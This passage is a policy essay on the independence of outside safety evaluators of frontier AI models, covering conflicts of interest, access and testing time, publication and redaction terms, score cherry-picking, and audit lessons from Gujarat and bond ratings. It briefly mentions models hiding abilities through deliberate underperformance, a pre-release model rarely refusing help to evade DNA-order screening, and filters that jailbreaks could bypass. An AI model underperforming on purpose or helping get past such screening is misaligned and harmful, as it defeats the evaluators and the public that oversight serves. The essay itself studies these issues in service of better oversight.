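Recent and future employment is his best-supported criticism. The checklist's question about people who "simultaneously" work for the company misses anyone who left last month or hopes to join next month. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

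- One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its system card for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

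In the first example, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures. METR told its readers about the job talks even though the question did not require it to, so the general duty worked. The duty seems to have failed in the second example. A question with a 48-month window would have caught the earlier job, and the forum could add one in a single line.

The job talks also show that the direction of a bias can be hard to predict. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported this as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The finding might please investors and alarm people worried about safety, so it isn't obvious which answer someone hoping for a job at Anthropic would have leaned towards.

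AEF-1 leaves a narrower gap for control by a competitor. It bans control only by the company under test, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The real example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows Anthropic has any control. The open letter mostly closes this gap for embedded evaluators by ruling out ownership by any frontier AI company, though its wording might still allow a minority stake like this one.

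On family and friends, AEF-1's specific questions seem to cover only shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. They wouldn't cover the sister in the invented case, a close friend or a former colleague. METR has again disclosed more than it would need to answer the questions. But its statement that "some" staff have close relationships at AI companies doesn't help a reader much, because it could refer to a flatmate in the sales department or a spouse who runs the safety team.

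Donors' financial stakes are harder to judge. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assess oil companies. METR's ban on donations from frontier companies' employees does not cover outside investors. METR names many of its donors, so a determined reader could look up what they own. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the appearance of independence matters too, not only people's actual motives.

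He is right about appearances, but the argument explains what goes wrong in a report less well than the one about jobs does. A donor who only wanted AI shares to rise would have little reason to pay people to look for dangerous behaviour. Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators ask. Bak-Coleman traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors in this field worry especially about human extinction, so evaluators who depend on them may look harder for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms, although Transluce has also tested how models behave around mental health. That bias would not necessarily favour the companies.

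His last criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back. Evaluators and their allies largely agree. METR concedes the point in its statement about cordial relationships, and Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access. Disclosing this pressure does little, because every evaluator of unreleased models would have to disclose it. The open letter calls for protection from retaliation, and mentions lawsuits and loss of funding, but such protection would not guarantee an evaluator another invitation. Removing the pressure would take a law requiring evaluations, or someone other than the company choosing the evaluators.

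### The shortage of people without ties

The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that strict rules would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI at the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in it. They add that many experts own shares in AI companies, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude many of the people who know where that company's problems are likely to be.

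The shortage is a good argument against bans but a poor one against disclosure, because naming a former employer in a report removes nobody from the field. Most of Bak-Coleman's examples also concern ties that the checklist doesn't cover, so the shortage gives the forum no reason to leave "simultaneously" as it is. Even a general guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should report.

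Brundage and colleagues would base restrictions on a person's role when disclosing their ties to the company isn't enough. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company, while other members of the team could own some if they disclosed them. Someone who recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but could not lead the audit. They accept that a lead auditor might end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings would help, and they cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

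American heart specialists use a similar compromise when they write treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could do the same fairly easily. For example, the person in job talks with Anthropic could have explained how its systems work and let colleagues judge them.

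METR's conflict-of-interest policy leaves more to judgement. Staff write down each potential conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff decide what the outsider would think. They also weigh potential bias against the skills the project needs, and they deal with a shortage of those skills every day.

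Limits on income from a single client are the most concrete remedy. In other professions, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures suit frontier AI, because there are so few clients. Even an evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each, which is over both limits. To stay within 10%, it would need at least ten equal clients or a good deal of income from elsewhere.

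Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could also work for companies outside frontier AI. FAR.AI's cap shows that 10% is possible, and it is stricter because it covers all for-profit developers together. But FAR.AI relies on philanthropy. Under a cap like that, an evaluator needs at least $9 million from other sources for every $1 million it takes from AI developers, and for a research non-profit most of that will probably come from donors. Tight limits on company money would therefore make it more important to know what the donors own. If Bak-Coleman has read AEF-1 correctly, it does not require evaluators to find this out.

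## How access and publication terms shape the findings

Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to an AI company works on terms that the company largely sets. The company decides how long the tests can last, how much of the model the evaluator can see, which employees may talk to the evaluator and what the evaluator may publish. These terms can change the findings even when nobody intends them to.

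### Testing time

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and still got only four days, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. Under AEF-1, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The European Union's code of practice treats the same period as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes both passages and lists the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed since 2023.

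The list is rough because miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, and because many companies never disclose how long a test lasted. The table shows the most easily compared entries from 2025 and 2026, plus SecureBio's two tests of Astra models. The last row uses the dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | Evaluator | Testing time |
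|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
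| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | Just under three weeks, from first access to final report |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 comes closest to the guideline. METR received the model on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released it on 7 August, so METR had 20 business days if it kept access until the release. A shorter test may be enough for a minor update, especially if the evaluator has tested the company's earlier models and has most of its tools ready.

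Access time matters most for new kinds of test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that longer periods let evaluators design tests for a particular model, and debug or repeat the ones that go wrong. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. A less careful evaluator might have run its standard tests and reported finding nothing.

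Short tests also miss rare successes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who has time for only 50 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no successes. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A 1% success rate still matters because an attacker who can automate the attempts needs only one of them to work.

SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how extra time can help an evaluator. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In one test, it asks a model to help get a dangerous order past the screening that DNA suppliers use. An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request, and SecureBio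 delivered its final report four days before the release. In four business days, SecureBio might have found the weakness but would have had little chance to check the fix.

### Depth of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the activity inside the network as it runs, and allows fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine these types of access with how much information the company shares about the model.

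| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

They believe each level matches one of the EU code's meanings of "appropriate" access. If they are right, a company could arguably satisfy the code with AL1.

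Evaluators with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability that is hidden by safeguards, refusals or deliberate underperformance. Some abilities may also appear only after fine-tuning, which an attacker who stole the model's weights could do and a black-box evaluator cannot. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter, but the model itself still refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also supplied a version without any biological safeguards.

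Limited access can lead evaluators to raise false alarms as well as miss risks, though false alarms get less attention. An evaluator who sees one alarming result and can't repeat the test may mistake a fluke for a real ability. One who doesn't know which safeguards the released model will have may overstate what the public could do with it.

SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra depended on which versions it tested. If it had seen only the early version without filters, it would have warned about a weakness that OpenAI had fixed by launch. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so testing only those would have hidden the fact that the underlying model barely refused at all. The model's low refusal rate mattered because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

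Deeper access can also make a measurement more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A black-box evaluator would need to ask the question about 320 times to estimate that rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If the model answers immediately with a single letter, a grey-box evaluator can read the probability directly.

Companies have reasons to limit access besides the fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. An outsider might work out a model's size from its output probabilities, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site rooms for reading documents. They are less sure about newer technical tools for inspecting a model without exposing its secrets. These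 tools still need to become more efficient on large computations.

The EU may settle part of this by law, at least for its own checks. The AI Act mentions access to models through a programming interface (API) or other "appropriate technical means". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would specify that this access includes the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Those powers would belong to the European Commission, so they wouldn't directly help an evaluator negotiating a voluntary test.

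Evaluators need complete records even when they have good access to a model. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but on the original schedule they would have written their report without those transcripts.

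### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, which is hard to learn from test scores. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's report on OpenAI's embedded programme that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo Research can talk freely only to people on a pre-approved list.

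OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list, and that assessors have a way to get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the programme gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

A pre-approved list of employees also affects whom Apollo hears from. OpenAI probably chooses people who know the systems well, and they may be the best people to answer technical questions. But an employee who thinks the company is cutting corners is less likely to be on the list, and may not want to talk if Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. Knowledgeable, contented employees could answer all of Apollo's questions accurately without raising a problem it hadn't thought to ask about.

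Evaluators with wider access to staff see poor evidence as well as good. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it saw informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR could compare the polls with other data and decide how much weight to give them, while an evaluator without access to Slack has to rely on whatever the company passes on.

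The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers concerns what employees may safely tell evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

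The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

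Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, but such rules can easily cover the details an evaluator most needs. The firing may affect future evaluations even if it was justified, because an employee who watched a colleague lose a job after working with METR has a reason to be careful with the next evaluator.

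### Approval before publication

The contract determines what an evaluator can publish. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts require its written approval for publication, and the company said it reviews evaluators' work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Asking a company to check for errors is sensible, but if OpenAI can withhold approval over accuracy, it can also block publication when it disagrees with the evaluator about what a result means.

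The definition of a "non-public" model covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Evaluators often test early versions, so the clause can keep their results confidential even after the finished model is on sale. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people will still need the results by then.

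OpenAI's practice has been more permissive than this wording suggests. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and SecureBio has published what it found in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But published reports can't show how often OpenAI refused approval, or how often an evaluator left something out because it expected a refusal. The excerpts are also only illustrative, and newer contracts may differ.

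In September 2026, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. The private talks lagged behind these promises until at least 5 October, although one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

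A right to redact is better for readers than a right to approve. A company with a right to approve a report can block it over its tone or timing, and the public may never learn that the report existed. Redactions leave gaps that the evaluator can point out. However, someone with knowledge of the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In those cases, a company can redact the evidence for a finding while leaving the finding in place.

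Feedback can change a report even when nothing is redacted. METR and Redwood Research said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. Most people will learn about such a report from its summary or the news, so a change of emphasis may affect their understanding more than a missing detail would.

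### Conclusions without the evidence

METR staff assessed AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything those conclusions depended on. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's statement of these terms in German.

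Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers still got the main estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

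thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was also removed. METR had concluded that it saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reported that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that METR was not confident in this conclusion. The conclusion is probably the part of the report that matters most for the near future, and readers have very little to check it against.

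METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Another competent team might have reached a noticeably different estimate, so readers lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

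Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

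The roadmap argument is serious, because a report on dangerous acceleration would do harm if every other lab could learn from it how to accelerate. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors shortly before its planned share sale. Outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which it removed for business reasons.

Someone who has seen the full text of a report can help readers judge whether its redactions are justified. In its October review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) found that the redactions to the public version were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR appears to have reviewed the redactions in METR's own report from a year later.

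Redaction has not stopped METR from publishing unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic. In May 2026 METR published its view that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, although the public version of Anthropic's report lacked five passages that METR had read. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. In both cases readers learned METR's opinion but could only partly check the reasons for it.

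### Companies that leave quietly

Some terms affect whether a company appears in a report. For its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participant before writing the public one. A company could leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for inclusion. In principle, a company could read an unflattering private report and then drop out.

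The summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the other terms unusually openly. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The public report therefore omits some supporting details without marking the gaps. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

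Leaving out claims that the evidence doesn't firmly support is normally good editing, but METR may have applied this standard more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. METR said that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to challenge. It stands by its claims and conclusions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

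The terms also improved on METR's earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. This time the companies only saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

Companies that leave silently can distort the public picture even if every report is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes private reports on 100 companies, and 30 of the reports are unfavourable. If half of those 30 companies leave silently and all the others stay, the evaluator publishes 85 reports, of which 15 are unfavourable. The published unfavourable share is then 15/85, or about 18%, instead of the true 30%.

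Announcing just the number of exits would help a lot, because readers would then know that 15 of the 100 reports were missing. The true share of unfavourable reports could be anywhere from 15%, if all the missing ones were favourable, to 30%, if none were. Readers still couldn't tell where in that range the share fell, but they would know not to rely on the 18%. A stricter rule on redaction would help in the same way. SecureBio, for example, promises to state whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

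### The best of several scores

Companies can also get a flattering result by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each score includes random error that follows a bell curve. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in the long run, but the gap is typically about 1.13 standard deviations (a measure of the usual size of the error), so the higher score is too high by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. With four equally good versions, the best score is too high by about 1.03 standard deviations. On a test where the standard deviation is three percentage points, the best of four would look about three points better than it is.

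*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about two standard deviations too high through luck alone.

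The platform replied that any company could submit more versions for testing, and that it published scores only for models that companies released. Versions of a model also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, not only luckier. If the true differences are as large as the random errors, the best of four versions scores too high by about 0.73 standard deviations of the random error, compared with 1.03 if all four were equally good. New votes after the release reduce this overestimate further. When the private votes make up a tenth of the total, only a tenth of it remains.

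This reply is fair about luck, but it holds only if people get the version that earned the high score. Earlier in 2025, Meta's highly ranked entry had turned out to be a version customised to win such votes, not the Llama 4 model that the public could download. The platform said it would tighten its rules in response.

Safety tests have the same weakness whenever a company has several versions of a model and can choose which result to report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the same version over time, so that others can repeat the tests and companies can't pick out their best runs. An evaluator can also remove the effect of luck by retesting the chosen version and ignoring its earlier score, but few could run a second round of tests in four business days.

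## What changes when someone else picks the evaluator

A company that can publish the best of several scores may also be able to hire the evaluator most likely to reach a mild conclusion. The obvious remedy is to have someone else hire the evaluator. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI companies, but economists have run a trial with polluting factories, and others have studied what happened when a bond-rating agency changed who paid it.

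### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to be audited every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the boiler stack and the drains, and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards that would look respectable in AI evaluation today. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

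The audits were still mostly worthless, and everyone involved knew it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

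The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random, over two years. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
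4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors they might do so. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

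Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of the re-checked readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56% were. The auditors' readings for airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the re-checks put only 19% there and 59% over it.

Under the new system, the gap between reported and true compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

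Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimated difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

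Honest reports could have this effect because the regulator acted on evidence. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all four changes together, so this experiment doesn't prove that random assignment works by itself. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. Testing every combination of the four would have taken 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

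They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still have a reason to skip the measurements. If the auditor were paid well but nobody re-checked the work, the plant could bribe the auditor. Re-checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

The data give limited evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed between the two years.

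The other hint is that audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked reported more accurately, even at plants in the old system, which still chose and paid them. The researchers treat this as tentative. It is encouraging for AI because evaluators' work can be re-checked even if the company still chooses them. But the Gujarat study can't show how much of the 80% fall came from random assignment.

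### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the years in between to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

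While investors paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. Ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, or with weaker credit, where the borrower had more to gain from a favorable rating.

This study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does. The comparison with Moody's also removes the influence of anything that affected both agencies, such as the recession of the time. But the study covers only one policy change at one agency, which chose when to make it. The higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong either, since Standard and Poor's could have been too harsh before. The link between ratings and fees is harder to explain innocently. Strobl and Xia found a similar pattern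 in a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite. The gap in ratings between an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors was wider when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Credit ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market where each agency's ratings are right on average. A borrower can look at several ratings and publish only the best one, and investors take it at face value. Published ratings are then too high on average, because the highest of several ratings tends to be an overestimate.

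The bias grows with the agencies' disagreement, so it is larger for complex products. Agencies give similar ratings to a simple bond, so the borrower gains little by shopping around. If two agencies' errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a grade, the higher of their two ratings will be about 0.14 grades too high on average. If the product is so complicated that the standard deviation is two grades, the higher rating will be more than a full grade too high on average. Adding more agencies increases the bias, because the borrower has more ratings to choose from.

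In the model, the bias is smaller if investors commission the ratings. But each investor would rather read a rating that someone else has paid for, so there may be no ratings at all. In 2008, New York's attorney general tried a different remedy, an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment up front. OpenAI's offer to pay evaluators regardless of what they find is similar. It gives evaluators less reason to please the client, but the client can still choose whom to hire.

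### From factories and bonds to AI

The incentive to be lenient probably carries over to AI, and may be stronger there. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, but an evaluator that loses one frontier AI company loses a large part of its market. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, the chapter's drafters say they expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

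Shopping for a favourable result is likely to occur in AI evaluation too, because few products are as hard to judge as an unreleased model. Two honest teams can easily disagree about one, as METR's uncertainty over Anthropic's rate of progress suggests. A company can read what each evaluator has published and hire the one most likely to be favourable, without having to commission two reports and suppress the worse one.

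The size of the Gujarat effect is much less likely to carry over. Auditors there were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, but nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent their results, so there is less false reporting to remove. Any leniency in AI evaluation is more likely to affect the choice of questions and the wording of conclusions, and repeating the tests would not reveal either.

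AI companies also usually have no agreed pass mark to meet. A plant in Gujarat needed a particle reading below 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so it knew exactly what result to pay an auditor for. Without such a threshold, a lenient report is worth less to an AI company, but leniency is also harder to detect because nobody can compare a judgement such as "the risk is low" with a true reading.

Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. If audits start to protect companies in court, companies will have more reason to look for an auditor who is likely to give them a good report.

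Re-checks should be easier for AI evaluations than they were for the plant audits in Gujarat. The colleges had to measure a plant's smoke days after the auditor had left, when the plant might have been running differently. A second team can test the same version of an AI model months later, if the company keeps it available. Repeating automated tests for a random sample of evaluations would cost little, though repeating expert judgements would be much more expensive.

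### Who else could choose

Government institutes are the most direct alternative. Officials decide what to test, public employees do the work and taxpayers fund it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list the advantages as security, independence from the companies and access to classified information. They are discussing who should design evaluations, but the same advantages apply to running them. They list the disadvantages as cost and the lack of support for a wider field of evaluators.

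An institute's dependence on its government is a bigger weakness. The current American administration was suspicious of outside evaluators before it endorsed them in September 2026. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials distrusted the ideological leanings of the groups best suited to the work, and that the president's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Ministers who hold that view may change an institute's budget or the questions it studies. The British and American institutes still need a company's consent to test an unreleased model, so the company still has some choice over who evaluates it.

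In a public tender, a government describes the work it needs, organisations bid, and officials choose the winner. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has already used one. SecureBio (2026) announced that its consortium, led by FAR.AI, had won a three-year contract to monitor how AI might widen access to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio's share of the work includes supplying ready-made biological tests, writing new ones and comparing models with human experts.

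A tender changes who pays, but the winners may still depend on the companies for other work. SecureBio also tests models for OpenAI and is reviewing a risk report for Anthropic, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with both. Tenders are also slow, and a three-year contract is better suited to building tests than to examining a model that comes out next month.

A pooled fund would break the financial link between an evaluator and the company it tests. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set the criteria for assessors, select them and pay them. They also recommend rotating assessors after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the company picks the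 replacement, but under this plan the fund would choose the new assessor.

The fund's main weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. They could stop paying after a harsh report, and the fund couldn't make them admit the evaluator it chose. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, so the industry's own association would help set up a body meant to be independent of the industry. A compulsory levy would solve the payment problem, but it would need a law.

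Random assignment from an approved list comes closest to the Gujarat design. A public body would vet evaluators and then pick one at random for each model. Suppose the list has five equally skilled evaluators, one of them lenient. A company that can choose may hire the lenient one every time. Under random assignment, it would get that evaluator a fifth of the time, and the evaluator would gain no extra work by being lenient.

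A lottery works badly when the list of evaluators is short. If only two teams can test a model's knowledge of virology, the lottery only chooses between those two, and a draw from a longer list might give the job to experts in hacking. Companies would also want to veto evaluators that might carry secrets to a rival, and if they didn't have to give a reason, one veto could remove the strictest of three candidates. No AI rule described here uses a lottery, but a lottery could start with automated tests, which more teams can run.

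Using several evaluators at once could help even if the company chooses them all. They would answer the same question separately, and they would all need to publish, because in Skreta and Veldkamp's model extra raters make the bias worse if the client decides which results to release. If they all publish, readers can see how much the answer depends on the evaluator, and researchers can compare the evaluators' leniency over time.

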